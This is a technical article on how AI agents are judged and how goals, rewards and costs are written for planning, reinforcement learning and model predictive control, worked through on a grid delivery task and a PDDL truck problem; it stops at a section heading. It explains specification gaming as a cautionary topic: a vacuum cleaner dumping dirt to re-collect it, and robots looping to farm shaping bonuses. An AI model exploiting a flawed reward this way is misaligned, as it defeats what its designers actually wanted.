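# Task-specific objectives as the measure of success in planning, reinforcement learning and model-based agents

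## What it means to judge an agent by its results

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. A robot may have cameras and motors, while a program may only receive keystrokes and files and produce text. People who build agents usually judge them by their results in one particular job, such as whether a parcel arrived, how many tests a program passed, or how fast a drone finished a course. To build the agent, they must also turn that standard into a rule a machine can use, and three research traditions do this in different ways. Classical planning uses a goal, which is a condition that the world either satisfies or does not. Reinforcement learning uses a reward, which is a number that follows each action and whose total the agent should maximize. Optimal control assigns a cost to each moment of a predicted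 future and searches for actions that keep the total low.

Much of the common vocabulary comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes an agent from the outside, as a table. Each row pairs a percept sequence, the complete history of what the agent has perceived, with the action the agent takes after it. Nobody builds the table, which for a chess player alone would need about 35¹⁰⁰ rows. A compact program produces the same actions instead. An outside judge needs to know only the table, not the program, because two programs that produce the same table have the same effects on the world, at least where speed does not matter. Judging agents then requires explaining why one table is better than another.

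### Rational choice and bad luck

Russell and Norvig judge an agent by a performance measure, the standard that a designer or user applies to its results. The third edition of their chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines this measure over the sequence of states that the environment passes through. They insist on the environment's states because an agent scored on its own opinion of its work could get a perfect score by deluding itself. They define a rational agent as one that, for every possible percept sequence, selects an action with the highest expected performance, given the evidence so far and any knowledge the designer built in.

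Judging an agent by its results usually means judging it by its expected results. Russell and Norvig give the example of a pedestrian who sees an old friend across the street and, with no traffic nearby and no reason to hurry elsewhere, starts to cross. A cargo door falls off a passing airliner and kills the pedestrian. They count the decision to cross as rational because most such crossings succeed and the pedestrian could see no sign of the falling door. Someone with radar that detected falling doors would have done better without being more rational. They don't require an agent to choose whatever action turns out best after the fact because no engineer could meet that specification. One run is therefore weak evidence for or against an agent, and a fair test needs many runs or a calculation of the average.

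The definition of rationality also requires an agent to gather information when doing so would raise the expected result. Suppose a lorry comes as a pedestrian crosses a busy road. Crossing without looking was irrational even though the lorry was not among the percepts, because the pedestrian already knew enough to see the risk and could have looked first. The definition does not account for the time and computation that thinking takes, but two other notions do. Satisficing means accepting the first solution that is good enough, and bounded optimality means using the best program that a given machine can run.

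### The vacuum cleaner

Russell and Norvig's standard example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. One simple program sucks if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. Whether this program is rational depends on the performance measure. Suppose the cleaner earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, clean squares stay clean, and the cleaner has the map from the start. Then no other program has a higher expected score. If the cleaner also loses a point for every move, the same program does badly, because it keeps moving even when both squares are clean and so loses one of the two points it earns at each step. A better program would stop once both squares are clean, or, if dirt can return, stop and check now and then.

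The example is best known for showing what happens when the designer picks the wrong measure. A rational agent can maximise a reasonable-sounding measure, the amount of dirt removed in an eight-hour shift, by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. In the 1995 version, a clever agent brings in a fresh load of dirt each morning. Russell and Norvig advise basing the measure on what the designer wants, a clean floor, rather than on how the designer thinks a good cleaner behaves. Sucking up dirt produces a clean floor in the circumstances the designer had in mind, but an agent that compares all the behaviours open to it will also consider ways to remove dirt without keeping the floor clean.

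The advice can be hard to follow because, as Russell and Norvig concede in a footnote, it is harder to determine how clean a floor is than to weigh the dirt collected. Designers who measure behaviour often do so because it is more practical. Measuring the floor's cleanliness also requires someone to decide how to weigh results at different times. Two cleaners may achieve the same average cleanliness, one by mediocre work all day and the other by working energetically between long breaks, and the average does not distinguish them. A measure confined to the first hour would favour machines that start fast and then idle. The three traditions make this decision in different parts of their formal rules.

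### Measure, objective and surrogate

The people who judge an agent apply their own performance measure, which need not appear anywhere in the agent's program. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a calculator's square-root function. To find the root of x, the program starts from the guess z = 1, repeatedly replaces z by z − (z² − x)/(2z), and stops once z² is within 10⁻¹⁵ of x. If the user wants the root correct to fifteen decimal places, this test checks the wrong quantity, since it measures the error in z² rather than in z. It is still strict enough for an input such as 1.5. For x = 10⁻²⁰, however, the true root is 10⁻¹⁰, yet the loop stops at about 3 × 10⁻⁸ because the square of that number is already close enough to x. The answer is wrong from the eighth decimal place on, even though the program did exactly what its author wrote.

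The stopping test is an example of an objective, the formal rule that a designer gives an agent for one task, whether as a goal, a reward or a cost. An objective may differ from the performance measure, as it does here. Often the agent also uses a surrogate, a quantity it computes in place of the objective because the objective is too slow or awkward to use directly.

Choosing a route for a self-driving car involves a performance measure, an objective and a surrogate. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, notes that travel time can quantify success at this task, alongside safety, comfort, fuel and tolls. A passenger's performance measure includes all of these, but an engineer who writes the objective "minimise travel time" omits most of them. The route-finder cannot compute the travel time of every possible route, so it may rank its options by a surrogate, the straight-line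 distance to the destination, which takes almost no time to compute.

An agent can produce a bad result because its objective omits something we care about or because the surrogate it uses to guide its search is misleading. The two failures can look alike to a passenger in a self-driving car, but they need different fixes. If the car arrives quickly with a sick passenger, the objective left out comfort, and a faster computer will not help. If the car follows the straight line to a river bank with no bridge, the objective was sound, but the surrogate misled the search. More computation or a better estimate would have found the bridge. Extra computing power can even make the first kind of failure worse, because a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt is more likely to discover that it can dump the dirt and collect it again if it searches better.

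Planners systematically produce surrogates, usually heuristics, which are quick estimates of the remaining distance to the goal. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) describes a common way to compute one. The planner simplifies the problem so that no action undoes anything, solves the simplified version, and uses the length of that solution as the estimate for the real problem. The estimate guides the search, but a finished plan is still judged by whether it reaches the goal.

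### One notation for three traditions

Planning, reinforcement learning and control use different symbols for much the same objects. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard et al., 2026) offers a shared notation, most of which also works for planning. A state s describes the situation at one moment, and an action a is something the agent can do in it. A model describes how actions change the state. If the outcome is certain, the model is a function f, and the next state is f(s, a). If it is uncertain, the model gives a probability p(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′. A designer may write the model, or the agent may learn it from data, in which case researchers often call it a world model.

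A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one that satisfies the goal. A policy, written π, gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every state. If something unexpected happens, such as someone pushing a robot off its path, a policy still gives the robot an action, whereas a fixed plan was made for states the robot is no longer in.

**A goal to reach.** Let G be the set of states that satisfy the goal, and let c(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in state s. The planning problem is to choose a number of steps n and actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that

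minimise c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)
so that sₙ is in G, where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

Costs stop accumulating when the agent reaches the goal set G. The simplest form of the problem has no costs, and any plan that ends in G succeeds.

This way of stating a task developed in robot research at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). From 1966 to 1972 the institute worked on Shakey, which SRI's *Shakey the Robot* describes as the first mobile robot able to perceive and reason about its surroundings. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a problem solver designed for that research. The solver represents the world as a set of logical statements and the goal as a formula. "Push a box to place b" becomes ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which means that some u is a box and is at b. Each operation has a precondition, a list of statements it makes true and a list of statements it removes. Any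 statement on neither list stays as it was. A theorem prover checks whether the goal follows from the statements that hold. Any box at b satisfies the goal, after any number of pushes. If the person who asked had a particular box in mind, that preference is part of the performance measure but not of the objective.

**A reward to accumulate.** In reinforcement learning a number r(s, a) follows each action, and the problem is to find a policy π that

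maximises E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E stands for the average over everything chance may do. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay; at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The value function V(s) is the same expected sum starting from state s. For a policy π that picks one action in each state, it obeys

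V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ E[ V(s′) ],

so that the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. An agent with accurate values for the best policy can look one step ahead and still act well over the long run.

Richard Bellman worked out this recursion in the 1950s under the name dynamic programming, on the principle that every part of an optimal solution must itself be optimal. His methods required a model. According to *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi et al., 2026), engineers without a model first estimated one from data and then ran dynamic programming on the estimate. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton merged the two stages, so that the agent improves its values while still learning what its actions do. The reward hypothesis, which holds that a reward can express every goal, is disputed.

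**A cost to keep low.** The control version fixes the number of steps n in advance. From the current state s₀, the controller chooses actions that

minimise c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + e(sₙ)
subject to sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) and g(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0 at every step.

Here n is the horizon, and e(sₙ) is a penalty on the last predicted state that stands in for everything beyond the horizon. In model predictive control, the controller carries out only the first action, observes the new state and solves the problem again. A classic cost for a single variable is qs² + ra², where s is the distance from the target and a is the effort applied. The designer sets q and r, and so decides how much effort is justified to reduce a given error.

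The condition on g is a constraint, which a solution must never violate. *Agent Design Space*, a section of a textbook on computational agents, gives the example of a robot that brings Sam coffee. "Do not hurt anyone" has to hold in every state that the robot passes through. If Sam will put up with more mess for exceptionally good coffee, a designer can write mess as a penalty, which a large enough benefit outweighs. If hurting someone were also written as a penalty, a large enough benefit could outweigh that too.

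The term "optimal control" dates from the late 1950s and covered the design of controllers that minimise or maximise some measure of a system's behaviour over time. One of its methods was dynamic programming, which reinforcement learning also builds on, but researchers in the two fields tend to set different objectives. Vernade and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah. Reinforcement learning researchers reward it for running as far as it can within a time limit and leave the gait open. Control engineers have more often aimed to keep such a robot stable or make it follow a given trajectory. A controller that follows a slow trajectory perfectly therefore meets its objective in full, even though the robot runs slowly.

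### How far the formulations agree

Some of the differences are only in terminology. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a glossary in which an agent is a controller, a reward is the opposite of a cost, and planning means solving a dynamic programming problem with a known model. Georgiev and colleagues prove that minimising costs and maximising their negatives give the same best policies whenever the overall score is linear in the costs of the individual steps. This covers totals, discounted totals, long-run averages and the expected values of all three.

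Georgiev and colleagues call discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" for keeping infinite sums finite, and they give an example in which it keeps a robot from reaching a nearby goal. The robot starts at position 0 of a corridor that runs from 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. It can step left or right, and a step left from 0 leaves it at 0. An action taken at position x costs x + 1. Walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and nothing afterwards. Staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever, so without discounting the robot should walk. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total and walking costs about 11.4, so the best policy is to stay. With γ = 0.95, staying costs 20 and walking costs about 13.1, so the best policy is to walk.

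A designer could respond by choosing γ close to 1, which works in this corridor, but Georgiev and colleagues regard that as a patch. They propose expressing costs in real quantities, such as time, energy or money, and ending the count at the goal, though they allow that discounting may suit settings as unpredictable as financial markets. Their case is strongest for tasks that have an end. A thermostat or a power grid has no final state, so its designer needs some rule for weighing the near future against the far. One such rule is the average cost per step, but it can also favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose the robot earns a bonus each time it reaches the goal and then starts again. If the bonus is too small, the robot does better to circle for ever in a low-cost region. If it is too large, a short, higher-cost route can beat the lowest-cost one, because the robot collects the bonus more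 often.

None of these rules is a neutral translation of what somebody wanted, so understanding an agent requires knowing what its designer or user wanted, what the designer wrote down, and what the machine computed when it chose an action. It also helps to know when the machine did the computing. Geffner contrasts solvers, which use a model to work out an answer to each new problem, with learners, which derive a function from data or experience and afterwards only apply it. A planner that keeps its goal formula in memory can take a new goal right away, but a trained policy may contain no representation of the reward used to train it, and a designer who finds a mistake in that reward usually has to retrain the policy.

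## One delivery task written as a goal, a reward and a cost

A robot carries a parcel across a small grid from square (0,0) to a door at (4,0), moving one square at a time. The squares it can use form the border of a rectangle five squares wide and three high, and walls fill the middle. The straight route along the bottom takes 4 moves and crosses a wet square at (3,0), where the parcel breaks with probability 0.1. If the parcel breaks, the robot still reaches the door but has nothing to deliver. The dry detour goes up to (0,2), across to (4,2) and down to the door, which takes 8 moves.

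The robot's owner wants parcels to arrive intact and quickly. The straight route takes 4 moves and breaks about one parcel in ten, while the detour takes 8 moves and breaks none. The owner's wish is vague as a performance measure because it leaves open whether saving four moves is worth the risk of a broken parcel. The designer has to decide this when writing the objective, and can easily do so without noticing.

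### The goal version

In the planning version of the task, the goal is to get the parcel to the door undamaged, and each move costs 1. A classical planner's model gives every action one certain outcome, so the designer has to decide what happens on the wet square. The optimal, lowest-cost plan takes 4 moves if the designer ignores the danger and 8 if the designer forbids the wet square. Neither model includes the 0.1 risk, so changing it to 0.001 or 0.6 would leave both models and both plans the same.

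Whether a plan succeeds also depends on how the designer words the goal. If the goal is "robot at the door" instead of "whole parcel at the door", the 4-move plan satisfies it even in a model where the parcel always breaks.

When outcomes are uncertain, planning researchers replace the yes-or-no goal with the probability of reaching it. In *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) proposes first finding the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then choosing among them the one with the lowest average cost over the runs that succeed. This rule picks the detour because it reaches the goal with probability 1 rather than 0.9.

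The strict rule would also pick a detour of 8,000 moves, or one that avoided only a one-in-a-million risk. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, object to this with the example of a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. The person can swim, which is safer the farther upstream they start, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Under the strict rule, they always walk to the bridge. Freire and Delgado argue that a small extra risk of failure should be acceptable if it greatly reduces the cost. They are surely right about a parcel, though the strict rule is easier to defend when failure means drowning.

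### Turning the goal into a reward

*Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (Gehring, Asai and colleagues, 2021) describes the two usual ways to turn a planning problem into a reinforcement learning problem. The designer can give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, or a reward of −1 for every move until the agent reaches the goal.

With a reward of 1 for delivery and the discount factor γ applied once per move, including the first, the straight route is worth 0.9γ⁴ and the detour γ⁸. They are equal when γ⁴ = 0.9, or γ ≈ 0.974. The straight route is worth more at γ = 0.95 (0.733 against 0.663), but the detour is worth more at γ = 0.99 (0.923 against 0.865). Changing the discount factor can therefore change which route is better, even when the robot, the parcel and the floor stay the same.

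At γ = 0.95, a 10% chance of losing the parcel lowers a route's value as much as 2 extra moves would. At γ = 0.99, it lowers the value as much as about 10.5 extra moves. The detour adds 4 moves, so it is worth taking at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.95. A designer who discounts only to keep sums finite may not notice that the discount also sets this trade-off between risk and extra moves.

With a charge of 1 per move until delivery and no discounting, the detour costs 8. The straight route has an infinite expected cost, because a broken parcel never counts as delivered, so the charges never stop. The robot therefore takes the detour, however long it is. With discounting, endless charges add up to a finite sum, and the choice again flips at γ = 0.974. The threshold is the same because the discounted charge for N moves, γ(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), decreases linearly as γᴺ rises, so it ranks the routes exactly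 as the discounted delivery reward does.

Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, prove the general result for robots that can fall into traps, such as a staircase. If some plan is certain to reach the goal, then the best plan under an undiscounted charge per move is also certain to reach it. Neither discounted version gives that guarantee. The paper shows that this is because discounting makes an agent optimistic about uncertain outcomes. At γ = 0.95, for example, an even chance of delivering in 4 or 12 moves is worth 0.677, while a certain delivery in 8 moves is worth 0.663, although the average time is the same.

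The two translations also differ in how easy they are to learn from. Both are sparse, in that no route looks better than another until the robot has reached the door at least once, but Gehring and colleagues prefer the cost per move because it makes a learner explore more. A learner usually starts by valuing every action at 0. If only delivery is rewarded, the actions it has tried stay at 0 and look no worse than the rest. If each move has a cost of 1, their values fall below 0, and the learner turns to actions it hasn't tried. Earlier work had concluded that a learner with no prior information needs time at least exponential in the size of such a problem. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) prove that a cost for each action is enough to make the problem tractable.

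### Naming a price for each move

A designer can also combine the two, with a reward of 1 for delivery, a penalty of c for each move and no discount. The run ends at the door, whether or not the parcel is intact. The straight route is worth 0.9 − 4c and the detour 1 − 8c, so the two are equal at c = 0.025. Below that value the robot takes the detour, and above it the robot risks the wet square. If c is more than 0.225, both routes have negative value and the robot does best by staying where it is. This version has the advantage of making the trade-off explicit, since at c = 0.025 four moves offset a tenth of the reward for delivery.

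The right value of γ or c for one building may be wrong for the next. If the detour takes d more moves than the straight route, the choice flips at γ = 0.9^(1/d) and at c = 0.1/d. With 40 extra moves instead of 4, these thresholds become about 0.9974 and 0.0025. A robot with γ = 0.99 then goes back to risking parcels, although its designer chose that value to make it careful. Freire and Delgado prove that, for any one task, a γ close enough to 1 selects the policy with the better chance of success, as does a large enough penalty for giving up. They also prove that, for any fixed γ or penalty, there is some task in which the less reliable policy is selected.

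Their own proposal gives each run a score with two parts. One part falls as the cost rises but stays between fixed limits, and the other is a bonus K for reaching the goal. If K is larger than the gap between the limits, any successful run outscores any failed one, whatever the task. Suppose the first part is e^(−0.1n) for n moves and 0 for a run that never delivers. The detour scores higher if K is above about 1.54, and if K is above about 6 it scores higher however long it is. The designer still has to choose K, but can do so once, before knowing the map.

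### Forbidding the wet square or charging for it

Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, describe how operations research separates constraints, which determine which solutions are allowed, from the objective, which ranks the allowed solutions. In the delivery task, a constraint against entering the wet square rules out the straight route before any comparison, while a penalty keeps it as an option. If each move costs 1 and entering the wet square costs an extra w, the straight route costs 4 + w and the detour costs 8. The robot takes the detour if w is above 4, as it would under the constraint, and goes through the water if w is below 4.

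The constraint and the penalty produce different behaviour when the map changes. If someone parks a trolley on the detour, a robot with the constraint has no permitted route and stays put, while a robot with a penalty of w = 5 takes the straight route and delivers nine parcels out of ten. If the detour instead grows to 44 moves, the constraint still keeps the robot dry, but the penalty of 5 no longer does. Most owners would want the penalty if (3,0) is a puddle and only a parcel is at risk, but would want the robot to stop if it is a stairwell.

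The trolley's problem also arises in model predictive control. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that constraints can leave the optimiser with no solution, and the controller then has no action to carry out. Engineers therefore often replace a constraint with a penalty for violating it. If the penalty has a suitable form and a high enough weight, the controller obeys the constraint whenever it can, and otherwise violates it as little as possible. The weight must be above 4 on the original map and above 40 on the map with the 44-move detour.

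### The cost version and its horizon

Model predictive control adds the horizon, another number that can change the route. Reiter and colleagues describe the most common form, which uses a deterministic model and so leaves out uncertainty. The 0.1 disappears again, and the designer forbids the wet square. Suppose the robot may also wait, and the cost is the sum of its grid distances from the door after each move. Grid distance is the number of squares across plus the number up or down, ignoring walls.

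With a horizon of 12 steps, the detour takes the robot through squares at distances 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, where it stays, for a total cost of 26. Walking to (2,0), next to the wet square, and waiting there gives a distance of 3 followed by eleven 2s, for a total of 25. The robot therefore walks to (2,0) and stops. Waiting still has the lowest cost each time it plans again, so the parcel never arrives. With a horizon of 13, waiting costs 27 and the detour still costs 26, so the robot takes the detour and delivers the parcel. A robot already at (2,0) needs a longer horizon because it first has to walk back to the start. Leaving costs 33 in total and waiting costs 2 per step, so it leaves only if the horizon is at least 17.

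A longer horizon would fix this, but a better cost fixes it with less computing power. The owner cares about time, not distance from the door. Suppose the cost is 1 for each step until the robot arrives, plus the grid distance to the door from where the plan ends. A horizon of 7 is then enough, because the detour ends one square from the door, for a total cost of 7 + 1 = 8, while waiting at (2,0) has a total cost of 7 + 2 = 9.

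Grid distance is still a poor guide here, because it ignores both the walls and the ban on the wet square. If the final cost is the exact length of the remaining permitted route, one step of lookahead is enough. From the start, a step up costs 1 and leaves 7 moves, waiting costs 1 and leaves 8, and a step to the right costs 1 and leaves 9, so the robot steps up. Reiter and colleagues' survey gives the general rule that a final cost close to the true remaining cost allows a shorter horizon, and this is an extreme case of it. The true remaining cost is easy to count on this map, but for a walking robot it can be as hard to find as the solution itself.

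### A bonus for getting closer

A learning robot that is rewarded only for delivery may wander for a long time before it receives any reward. Designers often add small rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Suppose the robot also receives 0.1 for each step that brings it closer to the door in grid distance, with no penalty for stepping back. It can step from (0,0) to (1,0), collect 0.1, step back and repeat. At γ = 0.99, shuttling like this forever is worth 4.97, while taking the detour and collecting all the bonuses on the way is worth 1.49.

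Real learners have found such loops. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a soccer robot that gets a reward for reaching the ball and learns to "vibrate" against it, touching it repeatedly without trying to score.

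An obvious fix is to make delivery worth more. *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-Based Planning Agents* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) notes that designers usually give the goal an arbitrary large reward such as 9999, which fails if other states carry similarly large rewards. It shows that, for an agent that plans with an accurate model of a deterministic world, the goal's reward is large enough if its value, discounted to the latest acceptable step, exceeds the discounted total reward of every path that misses the goal. In the delivery task, delivery has to be worth roughly 5 at γ = 0.99 and roughly 50 at γ = 0.999. With no discount and no limit on the number of steps, no finite reward is enough.

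Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a repair that works for any size of reward. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number, and adds to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They prove that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In the delivery task, if Φ is −0.1 times the grid distance to the door and γ = 0.99, the step from (0,0) to (1,0) now earns 0.99 × (−0.3) + 0.4 = 0.103, and the step back earns −0.096.

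The robot seems to come out slightly ahead on each loop, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward. The robot still can't profit from looping, because every policy gets the same total discounted shaping reward over a whole run. In that total, a square's potential is added when the robot enters and subtracted when it leaves. These terms cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting square, which here adds 0.396 at γ = 0.99 and 0.38 at γ = 0.95.

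| Reward | Straight route | Detour | Endless shuttling |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.95, delivery only | 0.733 | 0.663 | 0 |
| γ = 0.95, plus 0.1 per step closer | 1.085 | 1.118 | 0.974 |
| γ = 0.95, plus potential-based shaping | 1.113 | 1.043 | 0.380 |
| γ = 0.99, delivery only | 0.865 | 0.923 | 0 |
| γ = 0.99, plus 0.1 per step closer | 1.255 | 1.491 | 4.975 |
| γ = 0.99, plus potential-based shaping | 1.261 | 1.319 | 0.396 |

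The simple bonus causes problems even at γ = 0.95, where shuttling from the start isn't the best policy. It reverses the ranking of the two routes, because the detour contains six steps towards the door and the straight route only four. It also makes never arriving the better choice for a robot with a broken parcel. From the wet square, that robot gets one last bonus worth 0.095 if it goes to the door, but about 0.93 if it shuttles forever.

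Klassen's lecture gives a short proof of the theorem. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals the average of the reward now plus γ times the best Q in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. This is the same equation for a task whose reward is r + F, so the values in the shaped task are the old values minus Φ(s). Every action available in a state loses the same amount, and the best one stays the best. The same subtraction works for the value of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original.

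Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other kind of addition to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular building, but the designer has to check.

The theorem holds only if the potential is zero in every state where a run ends, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Suppose the designer instead tries to give the same guidance by counting up from the start, with a potential of 0 at (0,0) and 0.4 at the door. The run ends before the final 0.4 is subtracted, so the robot receives an extra reward for arriving, whether or not the parcel is whole. At γ = 0.98, the detour is better by 0.851 to 0.830 without this potential, but the straight route is better by 1.192 to 1.184 with it.

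The theorem also doesn't guarantee fast learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by drawing exploration away from useful states. Grid distance has some of this effect in the delivery task at γ = 0.99, where it encourages early attempts along the straight route though the detour is better. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that has no shaping but starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates. Experience can therefore correct a bad potential as it would a bad first guess.

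The best first guess is the optimal value function. If Φ equals it, the best move in each square has an average shaped reward of 0 and every worse move has a negative one, so one step of lookahead is enough, as it was for the predictive controller. Designers don't have the exact values in advance, so they approximate them. In one of the test problems Klassen describes, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Dividing the grid distance by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the number of moves left, and the potential is minus that estimate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) instead uses guidance from a model trained on images and text. Errors in that guidance can slow learning, but they don't change the optimal policies.

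Gehring and colleagues use planning heuristics as their potentials. They first have to correct for discounting, because a planner counts 8 remaining moves as 8, while a learner with γ = 0.95 that leaves the first move undiscounted counts them as about 6.7. On eight sets of problems from planning competitions, their method needed less experience than learning from the sparse reward alone. In the block-stacking set, they trained on problems with 2 to 6 objects, and the learned values improved the search for plans in problems with up to 50 objects.

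## A classical planner that must reach a stated goal

A truck and a parcel are in Paris. The parcel's owner wants it in London, and the haulier wants the truck back in Paris afterwards. A classical planner can work out the steps if someone first writes down the facts, the possible actions and the goal. Planning researchers have shared a notation for these descriptions, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), since the first International Planning Competition in 1998. Its simplest form describes actions by their preconditions and effects, as the STRIPS problem solver did.

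### The task in PDDL

A PDDL task has two parts, as Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper on standards in planning research. The domain file defines the types of object, the predicates (such as "at") and the actions, which stay the same from one delivery to the next. The problem file specifies the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. To send a different parcel to a different city, a user changes only the problem file.

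The initial state here is {truck at Paris, parcel at Paris}, and the goal is {parcel at London, truck at Paris}. Each action has preconditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load at city c | parcel at c, truck at c | parcel in truck | parcel at c |
| Unload at city c | parcel in truck, truck at c | parcel at c | parcel in truck |
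| Drive from c to d | truck at c | truck at d | truck at c |

The shortest plan has four actions: load the parcel in Paris, drive to London, unload, and drive back.

Checking a plan is simple. A program, usually a validator called VAL, goes through the actions in order, confirms that each one's preconditions hold, updates the state, and compares the last state with the goal. Checking only the last state would not be enough because a run can reach the goal after an illegal step, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*.

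Finding a plan is much harder. The small delivery task has only six states, since the truck can be in two places and the parcel in three. With one truck, ten cities and ten parcels, there are 10 × 11¹⁰ states, or about 260 billion. Geffner notes that deciding whether a classical planning task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. Plan existence is among the hardest of these, and complete planners can need exponential time in the worst case. They are useful in practice because many real tasks have structure that a search can exploit.

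### An estimate that ignores what actions undo

Planners often find that structure through the simplified problem described earlier, in which no action undoes anything. Researchers call it the delete relaxation because it ignores the table's last column. Driving to London then puts the truck in London without removing it from Paris, so the relaxed plan needs only three steps to satisfy the goal: loading, driving and unloading. The real plan needs a fourth step, driving back to Paris.

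The relaxed task is easier because no action can undo what another has achieved. A planner can find a way to reach each goal fact separately and join the results, which takes only polynomial time. Every real plan also works in the relaxed task, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real one, and a task with no relaxed plan has no real plan either. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is hard, so the widely used FF heuristic, named after the planner Fast Forward, uses a reasonably short one.

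The estimate of three steps is wrong, but the planner mainly uses it to choose which state to explore next. It can first load the parcel or drive to London with an empty truck. After loading, the relaxed estimate is 2. After driving off empty, it is 3, because the truck has to return for the parcel. The true distances are 3 and 5, so both estimates are too low, but the estimate after loading is still the lower of the two.

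| Actions taken so far | Relaxed estimate | True number of steps left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| Load | 2 | 3 |
| Load, drive to London | 2 | 2 |
| Load, drive, unload | 1 | 1 |
| Load, drive, unload, drive back | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the truck makes progress but the estimate stays at 2. Hill climbing, which moves only to states with a lower estimate, would get stuck after loading. Greedy best-first search avoids this because it keeps a queue of all the states it has generated but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest estimate. After loading, that is the state with the loaded truck in London, so the search continues and finds the plan. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) compared the two methods on 900 competition tasks. With the FF heuristic, greedy best-first search solved 298 and hill climbing solved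 30.

The relaxation is least reliable when a task involves a resource that runs out. Suppose the truck has fuel for only one crossing. It cannot deliver the parcel and come home, but the relaxed estimate is still 3 because relaxed driving uses no fuel. Once the search reaches a state where the truck is in London with an empty tank, even the relaxed task has no solution, and the planner discards that state. When no states remain in the queue, the planner has shown that no plan exists.

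Fast Downward, a planner from the 2004 competition, searches in this way using several kinds of heuristic. It first rewrites the task using variables, so that the truck's location becomes one variable with two values rather than two separate facts. LAMA, a 2008 planner built on Fast Downward, combines the FF heuristic with landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. "Parcel in truck" and "truck at London" are landmarks of the delivery task, though neither appears in the goal. LAMA counts the landmarks still to be reached to get another estimate of how much work remains.

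These ideas have lasted, and LAMA still ranked fourth of 22 in one track of the 2023 competition. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) ran 29 planners from past competitions on the same tasks. The best planner from 1998 solved 42 tasks, Fast Forward from 2000 solved 537, LAMA's 2011 version solved 781, and the best planner from 2023 solved 953. Faster hardware can't explain that rise, because all the planners ran on the same modern machines.

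### Any plan, the cheapest plan or the best set of goals

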